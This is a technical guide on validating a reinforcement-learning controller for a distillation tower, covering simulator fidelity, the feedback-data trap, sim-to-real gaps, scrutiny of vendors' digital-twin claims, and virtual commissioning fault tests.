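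The 2018 edition of ANSI/ANS-3.5 (American Nuclear Society, 2019) has separate tests for steady states, transients, training scenarios, the reactor core and past events at the plant. The previous edition, *Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for Use in Operator Training and Examination* (American Nuclear Society, 2009), includes an appendix of examples showing how to apply the steady-state tolerances. A project that cites the standard in a contract should take its figures from the current edition. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) notes that plants can benchmark their simulators against actual events, which is especially valuable for upsets.

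### The feedback-data trap

A simulator can match the plant's records perfectly and still be dangerously wrong about a new controller. Suppose *x* is the distance of a level from its setpoint and *u* is the correction that operators apply. The plant follows

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.5\,u_t$$

The operators always apply *u* = −*x*, so the logs show *x* halving at every step. An engineer fits a model to those logs and gets

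$$x_{t+1} = 0.8\,x_t + 0.3\,u_t$$

With *u* = −*x*, this gives 0.8*x* − 0.3*x* = 0.5*x*, which is also a perfect fit. Any other model whose first coefficient exceeds its second by 0.5 fits equally well. Ten more years of the same logs would not show which model is right, and neither would a replay of held-out weeks or a closed-loop comparison, because the same rule sets *u* in every case.

Now a learned controller applies a much stronger correction, *u* = −5*x*. At each step, the model multiplies *x* by 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.7, while the plant multiplies it by 1 − 2.5 = −1.5.

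| Step | Plant and model under operators | Model under new controller | Plant under new controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.70 | −1.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.13 | −0.34 | −3.38 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 5.06 |

With a correction of *u* = −*kx*, the plant becomes unstable once *k* exceeds 4, but the model stays stable up to 6. A controller with *k* between 4 and 6 would therefore pass in the simulator, where the level overshoots and settles, but fail on the plant, where the level swings further each time until something trips.

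Someone has to move the valve for a reason unrelated to the level. If operators apply *u* = −*x* + *d*, where *d* is a deliberate test move, the plant's next value shifts by 0.5*d* and the model's by 0.3*d*. Random disturbances make this difference harder to measure. If they typically change *x* by 0.2 per step, operators can't reliably distinguish 0.5 from 0.3 with a single test move of size 1. Sixteen such moves reduce the uncertainty in the estimated coefficient to 0.05, which is enough. Four moves of size 2 would work as well, but each would disturb the process more.

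Ordinary records contain some accidental test moves. Another shift might correct more gently, with *u* = −0.8*x*. The plant would then multiply *x* by 0.6 and the model by 0.56, a difference that noise can easily hide. Soesanto identified models from industrial data recorded under closed-loop control. Such data can work if the inputs also moved independently of the outputs. The tower's team should check for that movement and schedule test moves if there is too little. Changing the outlet valve by 5 points for 15 minutes shifts the level by less than 4 points, so operators can make such moves while keeping the level within the 40–60% band. Engineers often switch the valve up and down on a random-looking schedule, so the moves are unlikely to coincide with a regular disturbance.

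### How training exploits simulator errors

A simulator's errors may make a finished PID controller perform better or worse in tests than it would on the plant. But reinforcement learning can exploit those errors, because it searches for whatever behaviour gets the most reward in the simulator. If the tower's simulator omits the leakage through the trays at low steam flow, cutting steam will appear to reduce purity very little. Training will then push the steam valve towards its lower limit, where the simulator is least accurate.

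The search has this effect even when the errors are random. Suppose 100 candidate control rules would each save 3% of the steam, but the simulator's estimates of those savings have independent errors, typically of 2 percentage points. The rule that looks best in the simulator will appear to save about 8%, but it will save 3% on the plant. A longer search widens this gap because it finds larger errors.

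*Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares training on a laboratory model with training on a linear one and concludes that the virtual environment should closely mimic the physical system. But no simulator is exact, so the team also needs methods that limit the effects of the remaining errors.

One is to vary the simulator's parameters during training, which is often called domain randomisation. In the example above, models with different valve effects fit the logs equally well, so the team could draw the effect at random between 0.3 and 0.7 for each training run and set the other number 0.5 higher. A controller trained only on the wrong model would choose about *u* = −2.67*x*, because that brings the simulated level to its setpoint in one step. On the plant it would overshoot by a third of the original deviation. Across the varied models, the correction with the smallest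 worst-case error is *u* = −2*x*, which leaves at most a fifth of the deviation after one step and happens to leave none on this plant. However, the method only covers what the team thought to vary. If every version of the simulator lacks the leaking trays, the controller can still exploit the omission.

Testing on a second, independent simulator can catch that kind of error. A different team should build it, preferably by a different method, since two models fitted to the same logs could have the same error. *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (2020) used one reactor simulator both to generate training data and to represent the plant. The researchers chose this setup to isolate the uncertainty in their data-driven models, which was reasonable for a proof of concept, but the test could not reveal errors in the simulator itself.

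The team should also report the worst result over an ensemble, which is a set of simulators that all agree with the plant data but differ in ways the data don't rule out. Take five models with valve effects of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 that all fit the operators' logs perfectly. The controller *u* = −5*x* is stable in the first and unstable in the other four. A team with only the first model would have approved it. Averages can also mislead. If 20 simulators of the tower show an average steam saving of 4%, but the level leaves its limits in one of them, the controller has failed the first gate, unless the PID loops also fail in that upset.

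Some researchers correct the controller after it reaches the plant. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a controller on a physical model and proposes further training on process data, because the controller may be suboptimal on the real process. *Reinforcement Learning (RL)-Based Process Controller Design* copies an existing MPC and then improves the copy by interacting with the process. Starting from a competent controller is safer than starting from an untrained one. In Soesanto's thesis, pretraining in a simulator cut the number of process trips during later online training by a factor of 27. However, further training produces a new version of the controller that has not passed the earlier tests.

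### The measured size of the gap

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a controller's performance in the simulator and on the plant. The same gap can look small or large depending on how a team expresses it. Suppose the existing control uses 200 kg of steam per tonne of feed, and the simulator predicts 190 kg under the learned controller, but the plant then uses 196 kg. The prediction was wrong by only 3%, but the saving was 60% smaller than predicted. Before attributing the shortfall to simulator error, the team should rerun the simulator with the feed that the plant actually received, since a different feed could explain part of it.

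Few published measurements exist of the gap between simulation and real process plants, because few learned controllers have been run on real plants. Two recent studies of other equipment give some idea of it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) tested the same controllers on a simulated drone and a real one. *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (2026) compared a controller trained in simulation with one trained on the physical rig.

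| Equipment and measure | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drone, tracking error weighted by time | Same controllers, simulated and flown | 35–60% higher in flight |
| Drone, steady-state error | Same controllers, simulated and flown | Zero in both |
| Hydraulic actuator, error in following a target force | Simulator-trained and rig-trained controllers | Simulator-trained controller worse on every test signal except one at 0.5 Hz, where the two were about equal |

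The drone results are the closest to a direct measurement. In flight, the controllers followed changes less accurately but still reached their targets, so comparing only steady-state errors would have shown no gap. The time-weighted error multiplies each error by the time since the start, so small errors that persist count heavily, and a 50% rise doesn't mean that the drone strayed 50% further from its path.

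The hydraulic study compares two controllers instead of one controller in two settings, so it measures something slightly different. It shows what a team may lose by training only in a simulator, even one the researchers describe as high-precision. That loss includes any advantage the other controller gained from training on the test machine.

Neither range applies to the tower. A drone responds in fractions of a second and has no hourly purity samples, and the tower's valves and trays have their own faults. The team can estimate the tower's gap in advance from the spread of results across the ensemble, but can't measure it until the controller moves the real valves.

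## Checking a vendor's claims about a digital twin

If a plant buys its simulator, the vendor will probably call it a digital twin. Vendors use that name for many kinds of software, some of which cannot compute how a process changes over time and are therefore useless for testing a controller.

The US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) defines a digital twin as a model that imitates the structure, context and behaviour of a particular system, is continually updated with that system's data, makes predictions and informs decisions of some value. The model's results must also change the plant, either automatically or through a person who acts on them. A simulator of the tower whose parameters stay fixed after delivery does not meet this definition, although it could still run the 500 upsets for the first gate.

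### Models, shadows and twins

An older scheme, which Kritzinger and colleagues proposed for manufacturing in 2018, sorts the software by how data travel. *An Expert Survey on Models and Digital Twins* (Reif, Dittler and colleagues, 2025) summarises it.

| Name | Plant data reach the model | Results reach the plant | On the tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital model | By hand | By hand | An engineer loads last year's records into the simulator |
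| Digital shadow | Automatically | By hand | The simulator re-estimates tray efficiency every night, and operators read its forecasts |
| Digital twin | Automatically | Automatically | The simulator also calculates a steam valve position and writes it to the DCS |

When Kritzinger's group reviewed the literature, many of the systems that called themselves twins turned out to be models or shadows.

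The two definitions disagree about the middle row. Under the National Academies' wording, the tower's nightly simulator is a twin as soon as operators act on its forecasts. Brynes, King and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, take the stricter view that a twin must update the physical system autonomously, and they would call the same software a shadow. But they also apply their own twin architecture to the UK XFEL, a particle accelerator that is still only a proposal, so there is no machine to exchange data with. (A digital shadow has no connection with shadow mode.)

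Until the limited closed loop, the tower's team needs a simulator that reads plant data and sends nothing back. A strict twin writes to the plant by itself, so it already has closed-loop authority, which the learned controller has not yet qualified for. What a vendor's product can calculate therefore matters much more than whether it counts as a digital twin, and arguing over the name is mostly a waste of time.

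### Different products under one name

Engineers disagree about what "digital twin" means. In engineering.com's *Are We Ready for Digital Twins?* (2022), 30% of the engineers surveyed said it was a model that can simulate a product's full behaviour, and 17% said it was a model that receives data from sensors on the real product. Another 12% thought it was just a 3D model, and 10% didn't know.

Suppose four vendors each offer a "digital twin" of the tower, and the buyer asks them what the level in the tower's base will be five minutes after the feed stops, with the outlet valve left at 40%. The level starts at 50% and falls by 2 points a minute, so the right answer is a level of 40%.

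The first product is a 3D view of the tower. It can show a maintenance crew where the feed pump is and whether a crane can reach it, but it contains no equation for the level. The second is a dashboard that displays the current level reading and perhaps its trend over the past hour. The third is a planning model that estimates how much product the tower will make this month from a given feed. It may subtract a few hours of lost production, but it doesn't calculate changes from minute to minute. Only the fourth, a dynamic simulator, can calculate the 40% figure, and only if someone has entered the right vessel size.

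All four products could be worth buying, but marketing often doesn't make clear which one is for sale. Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026) describes Forge Cognition, from the automation company Honeywell Technologies, as a combination of "real-time digital twins" and AI agents. For the refinery version, the company mentions a digital twin built with Nvidia's Omniverse libraries. Developers use Omniverse both for detailed 3D scenes and for physical simulation, so a buyer can't tell from the word "twin" whether a refinery could use the result to test a controller.

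### How many plants have one

The National Academies acknowledge that some digital twins have had practical value, but their committee heard from experts in several information-gathering sessions that publicity about twins outweighs the evidence of success. The committee also found it hard to separate fact from aspiration, and blamed misinformation and a lack of agreement between fields. This judgement is expert opinion, and nobody counted successful and failed projects to reach it. *The role of computational science in digital twins*, by Willcox and Segundo, repeats the judgement, but it isn't independent support because Willcox chaired the committee.

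Automotive Testing Technology International reported on a survey in which 69% of organisations already used digital twins, but 71% of those had begun investing in the past year, so only about 20% of all the organisations had more than a year's experience. More than half of the respondents said they had limited knowledge of the technology or found it confusing, which casts some doubt on the 69%. Siemens (2023) describes what appears to be the same survey, conducted in 2022 with 2,007 professionals and commissioned by the simulation software company Altair.

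Reif and colleagues asked more specifically how people used digital models. They invited about 200 people from their professional networks in Germany and got 30 valid responses, more than half of them from academics. Of the 30 respondents, 23 did not synchronise their models with the physical equipment. Several standards treat this synchronisation as a precondition for a twin. Most respondents used their models for design and development, and few used them later in the equipment's life. This was not a random sample, and even if it had been, the true share without synchronisation could lie between about 59% and 88%. Many of Altair's 69% may also have been using unconnected models, but this is a guess, because the two surveys asked different people different questions.

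Academic work from 2025 doesn't settle the matter. Zech, Clark and Breu (2025) surveyed industrial practitioners online about their practices, the barriers they met and what they wanted for *An Empirical Analysis of Digital Twin Adoption*, a paper for the Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences. They start from the premise that the full potential of twins remains untapped. Fett, Wilking and colleagues (2025) combined 27 existing surveys and interviews in *Practical insights into the perception of digital twins* to bring academic research closer to what companies need. Combining surveys gives more respondents, but if one survey counts 3D models as twins and another doesn't, their combined adoption rate has no clear meaning.

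For process plants, the most relevant source is the review *Digital twins implementations in the chemical industry* (Szczeblewski and Gębicki, 2025). Szczeblewski works for a soda ash producer as well as a university, so the review has some contact with practice. Its abstract lists the areas where twins have been implemented, the software and the types of process, but gives no number of working installations and no measured saving. Its references include product pages from Siemens and AVEVA, and AVEVA's page advertises simulation software for building a plant's digital twin. A buyer who wants to know how many chemical plants run a twin should therefore look for named plants with dates of operation, and check whether the evidence for each comes from the plant or the twin's supplier.

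Trade surveys tend to be more favorable. Process Excellence Network's *Manufacturing firms reduce downtime & operational costs with digital twins* reports that over 40% of manufacturers were piloting digital twins. Almost two-thirds of the managers surveyed named lower downtime and operating costs as benefits, but their answers are much weaker evidence than a record of downtime before and after a twin was introduced.

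Hexagon's *Digital Twin Industry Report* draws on responses from 660 executives and senior leaders in 11 industries. Hexagon sells digital twins, and its page advertising the report offers readers a self-assessment of how advanced their company is. According to Geo Week News (2024), 19% of executives without a twin expected one to improve collaboration, while 44% of those with a twin said theirs had. Nearly 40% reported a "significant" reduction in carbon emissions, and the average reduction was 15%.

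Geo Week News compared one group's expectations with another group's experience when it concluded that reality outpaces expectations. Companies that expect a benefit are more likely to buy a twin, and executives who approved the purchase may be reluctant to call it a failure. The 15% is also hard to interpret without knowing what else changed, because a factory that installed a twin and a new boiler in the same year could attribute the gain to either.

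### When an updated model is worth having

The basic idea behind digital twins has a better track record than the term itself. The National Academies note that model predictive control has long combined models and data in a two-way loop, and that weather forecasters have long merged observations with numerical models. In Soesanto's thesis, which has "digital twin" in its title, measured process trips fell sharply after pretraining.

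Keeping a model up to date can help a learned controller. Suppose that in spring, opening the tower's steam valve by 2 points raises the base temperature by 3 °C. By autumn, dirt in the heat exchanger has cut the rise to 2.4 °C. A simulator with fixed parameters still predicts 3 °C, which is 25% too much, and a controller trained on it will apply too little steam. A twin that re-estimates the heat transfer every week will follow the change.

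The vendor can measure the benefit of updating the model by keeping a frozen copy and testing both versions on each new week of data before using that data for an update. If the average temperature error is 0.8 °C for the frozen copy and 0.3 °C for the updated version, updating has improved the predictions. The comparison needs to continue after sensor repairs, because updates can also make the model worse. For example, if a thermometer drifts and reads low, an update may wrongly attribute the change to dirt and alter a parameter that was correct.

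### Emerson and Aramco's "up to 98.5%"

Emerson (2026), a supplier of automation equipment and software, announced in April that its Aspen Hybrid Models had reached "up to 98.5%" accuracy in predicting yield and quality in key refinery units at the Saudi oil company Aramco. The models combine physical laws, machine learning and plant data. The announcement doesn't use the term "digital twin", but buyers of twins will see similar figures.

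The units are catalytic reformers, which turn low-octane naphtha into a high-octane petrol component. The models are part of Aramco's planning system, which covers several sites and time periods and helps decide how to blend feedstocks. Better yield estimates are useful there, and Ahmad Alkudmani, director of Aramco's global optimiser department, said they were reducing the manual adjustments his engineers had to make. Using the models for planning doesn't test how a reformer responds in the minutes after a valve moves.

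"Up to" means that 98.5% is the best result, and the average and worst are unknown. The same announcement lists 98.5% accuracy among the benefits that Aramco "aims to achieve", so it is unclear whether the figure is a result or a target. Emerson gives no formula for accuracy, no forecast horizon and no test period. It says the models draw on thousands of simulation cases from physical models calibrated with plant data, so the 98.5% could describe agreement with the plant or with those simulations. If the simulations are wrong, a model can agree with them and still predict the plant poorly.

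A percentage like this also needs a baseline for comparison. If a reformer's yield varies evenly between 78% and 82% over a year, someone who predicts 80% every day will be wrong by 1 point on average. That is 1.25% of the yield, so they could claim 98.75% accuracy without a model.

A digital twin that really is 98.5% accurate could still be poor for testing a controller, because small errors in the tower's feed flow add up in the simulated level. With a 1.5% error, the simulated level could drift from 50% to 30% within about 11 hours while the real level stays at 50%. The accuracy figure also barely reflects performance in serious upsets, because only about one decision in 4,400 on the tower occurs during one. A model that was 98.5% accurate in normal operation and entirely wrong in every serious upset would still average 98.48%.

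Computer Weekly's *Saudi Aramco deploys AI refinery system with Emerson* attributes the accuracy figure to the companies. It also reports that Aramco is extending the models to hydrocrackers, which break heavy oils into lighter ones, to validate that the approach scales. The reformer result therefore shouldn't be quoted for other units yet.

### Honeywell's $60 million a year at Dangote

On 26 October 2026, Honeywell Technologies announced Forge Plant Cognition, the refinery version of its platform, and estimated that it could bring the Dangote refinery in Lekki, Nigeria, more than $60 million a year. Chemical Processing described the announcement as a plan to deploy the system, so the estimate came before any operating results. In the text and footnotes of its release, Honeywell says that the estimate uses preliminary data, excludes implementation costs, assumes full capacity and carries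 no guarantee.

Honeywell estimates a benefit of more than 29 cents a barrel. Nairametrics' *Honeywell deploys AI at Dangote Refinery, targets $60 million in annual benefits* (2026) gives the refinery's original capacity as 650,000 barrels a day and its capacity since June as 700,000. At 29 cents a barrel, the benefit would be about $69 million a year at the original capacity and $74 million at the new one, so the $60 million headline figure is cautious if the 29 cents is right. A buyer should therefore ask to see the preliminary data behind the 29 cents.

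*Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported the launch of the underlying platform on 14 October, 12 days earlier, so there was little time to collect operating evidence from it elsewhere. Its pilot site was Nvidia's Voyager headquarters, which is an office campus, not a refinery. Honeywell's chief technology officer said that humans would run the platform for now, so any early benefit will depend on whether people follow its advice.

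It may be hard to tell later whether the estimate was right. In April, Honeywell (2026) had already announced other digital and automation technology to raise the same refinery's efficiency and throughput, and Dangote plans to expand the site to 1.4 million barrels a day by 2028. If throughput rises, the same increase could be credited to more than one project.

Prices make the problem worse. If the refinery's profit margin typically varies by $2 a barrel from month to month for reasons unrelated to the software, a simple before-and-after comparison would need about 380 months of data from each period to distinguish a gain of 29 cents from chance. If the owner can correct for prices, crude quality and the other projects well enough to reduce the variation to 20 cents, four months from each period would be enough. The owner and Honeywell would have to agree on that correction before the system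 starts.

### Questions for the vendor

The tower's team could put these questions to any vendor, whatever the product's name.

| Question | Answer to send back | Answer the team can check |
|---|---|---|
| Which variables does it predict? | "Tower performance" | Base level, base temperature and purity, with a separate error for each |
| Over what horizon? | "Real time" | 5, 15 and 60 minutes ahead, without corrections from later measurements |
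| On which held-out data? | "Validated on plant data" | Eight weeks of records that the vendor never received, including two feed changes |
| Under which upsets? | "All operating conditions" | A list that includes loss of feed and a stuck steam valve, with the evidence for each |
| How often does it update? | "Continuously" | Every Sunday, tray efficiency and heat transfer only, with a number for each version |
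| With what uncertainty? | "98.5% accurate" | A range for each prediction that should contain the true value 90% of the time |
| Has it predicted the effect of an action nobody had tried? | "It has learned from ten years of history" | A dated prediction from before the action, next to the measured result |

The team can check the first three answers with the replay tests it would use on its own simulator. It should also compare each forecast with a simple prediction that nothing will change.

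How well a digital twin predicts upsets depends on how the vendor built the model. Willcox and Segundo recommend relying mainly on a physical model where predictions go well beyond the data, and warn that machine learning aimed at good average performance may make large errors on rare events. A vendor that offers a model fitted to data should be able to explain how the model behaves in conditions the data don't cover.

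Frequent updates help forecasting but complicate testing. A twin that updates every Sunday has 52 versions a year, and the learned controller will have passed its simulated upset tests on only one of them. The National Academies call for validation to continue as the plant and the model change. The contract should at least let the team freeze a version, repeat a test on it and see which parameters each update changed.

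The National Academies also hold that a twin's output needs to include the confidence level of its predictions. The team can test whether that confidence is justified. If the vendor's ranges should contain the true value 90% of the time, about 36 of 40 well-separated predictions should fall inside them. If only 28 do, the ranges are too narrow, because true 90% ranges would contain 28 or fewer in less than one in 2,000 such tests.

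The last question is the hardest for a vendor to pass by luck. A good fit to ten years of records is not enough, because of the feedback-data trap. Before the test, the vendor should give the plant a written prediction of what will happen when operators open the tower's outlet valve by an extra 5 points for 15 minutes. The level should fall by 3.75 points. A model with only 60% of the true valve effect, like the faulty one in the feedback-data trap example, would predict a fall of 2.25 points. The team can then repeat the test with the steam valve and at a feed rate missing from the records, as long as the base level stays within the 40–60% band. A new vendor may have no such result from another plant, but it can get one on the tower in 15 minutes.

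## Connecting the control system to the simulator

The neural network on the tower will get its readings from the DCS, which will also check the network's commands, pass them to the valves and take over when something fails. A simulator that contains only the process and the network tests none of the DCS software. In virtual commissioning, engineers connect the plant's control program to the simulated process and run the two together as they would run the plant.

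### Building the test system

The team first loads the DCS program into either the physical controller or an emulator, a program on an ordinary computer that behaves like the controller. Simulator makers used to write their own copies of the control functions. Krause (2007), in *Virtual Commissioning of a Large LNG Plant*, describes these copies as somewhat inaccurate and slow to update. The emulator he developed for a gas liquefaction plant at Hammerfest, Norway, ran the original source code of the control functions and read the same configuration files as the real controllers.

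It is important to test the same control program that the plant will run. In a traditional factory test, engineers often add code that imitates the plant and remove it before delivery, according to *The use of process simulation models in virtual commissioning* by Worm, Kelderman and colleagues. The plant then runs a slightly different program from the one they tested.

Next, the test system has to simulate the input signals to the DCS and turn the DCS's commands back into valve positions. For example, a level transmitter typically sends 4 milliamps at the bottom of its range and 20 at the top, so the test system sends 12 for a level of 50%. It also supplies status signals, such as whether a pump is running.

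The process model is connected to the DCS signals, so the simulated level falls when the DCS opens the outlet valve. According to *Simulation for Virtual Commissioning* (Schumann, Hoyer and Premier, 2007), a model that only reproduces the signals is sufficient for debugging control functions.

Operators use the same screens as on the plant, so they can check that each alarm appears under the right name. A test engineer has a separate station for freezing sensors, cutting connections and returning the system to a saved state. The learned controller runs on its own server and exchanges data with the DCS through OPC UA, a common industrial communication standard. The controller version and the server should be exactly the ones the team intends to install.

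The factory acceptance test (FAT) then follows a written protocol. Hoernicke and Hansson (2015), in *Emulation to the rescue*, distinguish the FAT from the earlier integration test. In the integration test, engineers check the whole system against its specification. At the FAT, the customer is present and judges whether the system is the right product. Each item in the protocol needs a starting state, an action and an expected result. One item for the tower could read: "Level at 50%, learned controller on. Stop the feed pump. The PID loops take over within 10 seconds." Testers mark each item as passed, failed or "not possible", meaning the test system can't produce the situation. The team should move every "not possible" item to another test instead of dropping it.

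### Choosing between models, software and hardware

In a model-in-the-loop test, the control logic and the process are both models. A software-in-the-loop test replaces the modelled logic with the plant's real control program, running in an emulator. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the program runs on the physical controller. *A Framework for Effective Virtual Commissioning* (Korpai, Szántó and Csapó, 2024) also describes a hybrid method, in which engineers replace the simulated devices with real ones step by step.

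Model-in-the-loop testing is the cheapest and fastest option, so it suits tests that need many runs. If each of the tower's 500 simulated upsets lasts four hours, running them all on physical hardware would take 83 days because the hardware has to run in real time.

Software-in-the-loop testing is usually worthwhile for any controller that will write to a DCS. It can expose errors in logic, names, scaling and screens without any control hardware. It is also the most common method in the literature. Korpai and colleagues list 21 publications that use it and 11 that use hardware in the loop; seven use both. They explain that companies can't test hardware for long enough and universities don't always have the hardware.

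Hardware is worth paying for when timing could change the result. Krause's emulator left out network delays and task priorities, which he thought would matter only if a controller was overloaded. Timing did matter in *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025), which ran a predictive controller on a physical Siemens controller and simulated the process on a PC. It spread the calculation over many of the Siemens controller's cycles so that other tasks could run in between, and the calculation time and communication delays affected the simulated process. Much of that delay could have disappeared on a fast office computer.

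The tower's learned controller makes a decision every 15 minutes, so software-in-the-loop testing is enough for most of its tests. The logic that detects a loss of feed must respond within seconds, so the team should test it on a physical controller carrying its normal load.

Schumann and colleagues cite an estimate from Bayer's engineering company that an operator training simulator, which has similar parts, costs 0.5–1% of the investment in a plant. For a €20 million plant, that would be €100,000–200,000. They say the main obstacle is producing the process model quickly enough. A team that has already built a simulator to train its controller has done much of this work, but the remaining effort can still be considerable. In 2015, Hoernicke and Hansson of the automation supplier ABB wrote that emulation was not yet well established in factory tests because configuring the separate tools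 took so much work. Their article presents ABB software meant to solve that problem.

### Evidence that virtual commissioning finds faults

Korpai and colleagues found little in the literature about whether virtual commissioning is worthwhile. The clearest experiment is in *Nutzen der virtuellen Inbetriebnahme* ("The Use of Virtual Commissioning", 2006), in which Michael Zäh and colleagues in Munich compared developers who had a virtual machine with developers who did not. Wünsch, one of those colleagues, gives the details in his 2008 thesis, *Methoden für die virtuelle Inbetriebnahme automatisierter Produktionssysteme*. Two groups of 30 developers programmed the same can press, a small machine with 10 actuators and 17 sensors.

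When the groups moved to the real press, the programs from the group with the virtual machine met 84% of the requirements on average (Worm and colleagues report 85%), and those from the other group met 37%. The group with the virtual machine also needed about 75% less time on the real press and 15% less time overall.

However, the researchers gave that group a finished model. The exercise took 2.5 hours on average, so the 15% saving was little more than 20 minutes, probably less than it would take to build the model. The benefit is larger when time on the real machine is expensive, such as when a plant has stopped production for the work.

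Worm and colleagues asked whether testers find more errors with a detailed process model than with a simple one. Two teams used virtual commissioning to test the same modified control software for softening drinking water at a plant of the Dutch water company PWN. One team had hydraulic and water quality models that processed 93 signals in real time. The other had 20 simple relations, such as the flow at a given pump speed, and sliders for changing values by hand.

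A programmer who took no further part in the experiment had put 13 errors into the software. The design team found eight of them in unit tests, which check individual pieces of a program, leaving only five for the functional test that the experiment compared.

| Planted errors | Modified code | Unmodified code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Found in unit tests | 8 | 0 | 8 |
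| Found by the team with detailed models | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Found by the team with simple relations | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Never found | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The team with detailed models found an unrealistically high maximum for a hardness measurement. The team with simple relations found an old tag in an alarm display. This second team had decided not to test unmodified code, so the old tag was the only planted error it could have found. One error per team is far too few to rank the two systems.

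Both teams tried 78 of the test items. The team with detailed models judged 74 good, 3 wrong and 1 "not possible" to test. The team with simple relations judged 61 good, 4 wrong and 13 "not possible". The simple relations left more items untestable mostly because they didn't reproduce the consequences of an action, such as the bed of grains in a reactor dropping when the flow through it falls.

For the good and wrong items, Worm and colleagues report a chi-square test with p = 0.21. If the two systems were equally good at exposing errors, a difference at least this large would occur by chance 21% of the time. They wrongly state in their results that the null hypothesis of no difference "could be rejected", but correctly note in their conclusions that 0.21 is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The reported p-value is also doubtful, since an ordinary chi-square test on the published counts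 gives about 0.54, but neither value is evidence of a difference.

Each system had only one team, so the experiment couldn't separate the effect of the models from the effect of the people. The software's designer was on one team and its programmer on the other, and the researchers noticed that the operations supervisors' personal approaches influenced the results. They concluded that simple relations were enough for factory tests of drinking-water software, because errors showed up when a value crossed a threshold and its exact course didn't matter. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit from detailed models.

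The two experiments don't conflict, because Zäh's group compared having a virtual machine with having none, while Worm's compared two virtual plants. For the tower, a slider that pushes the level below 40% is enough to test whether the PID loops take over, but testing whether they bring the level back requires a process model.

Worm and colleagues also mention that virtual commissioning of the controls at Hammerfest found more than 500 items. Krause, their source, counts these under checks of the start-up and operating procedures that the process suppliers had provided, so some may have been mistakes in the procedures rather than in the control software. He took the number from a 2007 conference paper by Skjerven and Vist, and he doesn't define an "item" or break the total down by severity. The total alone doesn't show whether 500 was a lot for a system with 94,000 function blocks (the building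 blocks of its control program). Krause wrote while the plant was under construction, so he couldn't yet know what the tests had missed.

Hammerfest's owner, Statoil, could afford a much larger effort than most plant owners. Offshore's *Simulator aids Snøhvit process analysis* reports that Statoil ordered a complete model of the plant and its undersea gas fields in 2003, four years before Krause's paper. Engineer Live's *Smart tech to deliver fastest upstream start-up* reports that ABB used a simulator to improve 57 areas of the start-up at Aasta Hansteen, another Norwegian gas project, and estimated that this saved about 40 days of commissioning. ABB was a supplier to the project and made the estimate before the first gas flowed.

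### Six faults to test on the tower

Learned controllers depend on the same kinds of connections, though none of this evidence is about them. The tower's team could use the following tests, whose time limits and tolerances are invented.

| Fault | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped tags | Send 46% to the outlet valve and 49% to the steam valve. Then change one sensor reading at a time. | Each valve goes to its own value, and only the matching network input changes. |
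| Wrong units or scaling | Apply 4, 12 and 20 milliamps to each sensor input. | The server receives the bottom, middle and top of the sensor's range, within 0.1% of the range. |
| Stale or frozen data | Stop updating the server's copy of the level. Separately, freeze the level transmitter at 50%. | For the stale copy, the PID loops take over within 10 seconds. For the frozen transmitter, an alarm sounds within 2 minutes and the outlet loop switches to a second level sensor. |
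| Late answers | Delay the controller's answers by 5 seconds, 60 seconds and 15 minutes. | The DCS accepts the first and rejects the other two. The PID loops take over within 10 seconds of a missed deadline. |
| Jump at switch-over | Switch the learned controller off and on with the level at 42%, 50% and 58%. | Neither valve moves by more than 2 points in the first 10 seconds. |
| No reaction to lost communication | Unplug the network cable. Separately, stop the controller's program with the cable connected. Then restore each. | The PID loops take over within 10 seconds and keep control until an operator switches the learned controller back on. |

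Tags, which are the names of signals in the DCS, can be swapped when the DCS is connected to the simulator. *Multi-Agent Framework Leveraging Knowledge Graphs for Virtual Commissioning Models* (2026), which concerns factory machines, describes matching control variables to simulated objects as largely manual work, so mix-ups are easy. The DCS accepts any value between 45% and 50% for either valve, so its range check would miss a swap when both values are in that range. At Hammerfest, the emulator produced a list of signal names and ranges, which the simulator company used to automate the connections. This avoids typing errors, but if the list contains a swap, the simulator may have the same swap and the test will pass. Engineers therefore need to repeat the test with the real sensors and valves during the site acceptance test.

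**Wrong units or scaling.** Suppose a thermometer has a range of 0–200 °C, but someone has set the server to 50–150 °C. At 12 milliamps both ranges give 100 °C, so a test at that point alone would pass. At 16 milliamps the real temperature is 150 °C, but the server reads 125 °C.

The test system has to include the conversion between measured values and electrical signals. In *Hardware in the Loop Simulation for Industrial Process Control*, Fakir, Brunini and Godoy connected a physical DCS controller to two simulated tanks, with 4–20 milliamps representing a level of 0–2 metres. They left the sensor's conversion out of the simulation because the DCS would reverse it. That was reasonable for tuning a PID loop, which was their purpose, but a test without the conversion would not detect an incorrectly configured range.

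A neural network usually has a second conversion that rescales its inputs using averages from the training data. If those averages come from an older version, the network receives plausible but wrong numbers. To catch this, the team can feed 100 sets of readings to the network on the training computer, save the outputs, and then check that the plant's server produces the same outputs from the same readings.

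**Stale or frozen data.** If only the server's copy of the level is stale, the PID loops still have fresh readings and can take over safely. If the transmitter itself freezes, handing over to PID loops that read it would not help, so the table requires a second sensor. For example, suppose the transmitter's reading stays at 50% while the feed drops by a tenth, which is still inside the operating envelope. The real level falls by 0.2 percentage points a minute and reaches 30% after 100 minutes, while the screen still shows 50%. A frozen transmitter also takes longer to detect than a broken connection, so the gate's 10-second limit should start when the alarm sounds.

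If the controller makes a decision every 15 minutes, a delay of exactly 15 minutes is the hardest to notice, because each command arrives when the next one is due. A check that messages arrive regularly would pass, even though every command would be based on readings from 15 minutes earlier. Each command should therefore include the time its readings were taken. The distributed control system (DCS) can then reject any command based on readings more than, say, 30 seconds old, provided that the two computers' clocks agree.

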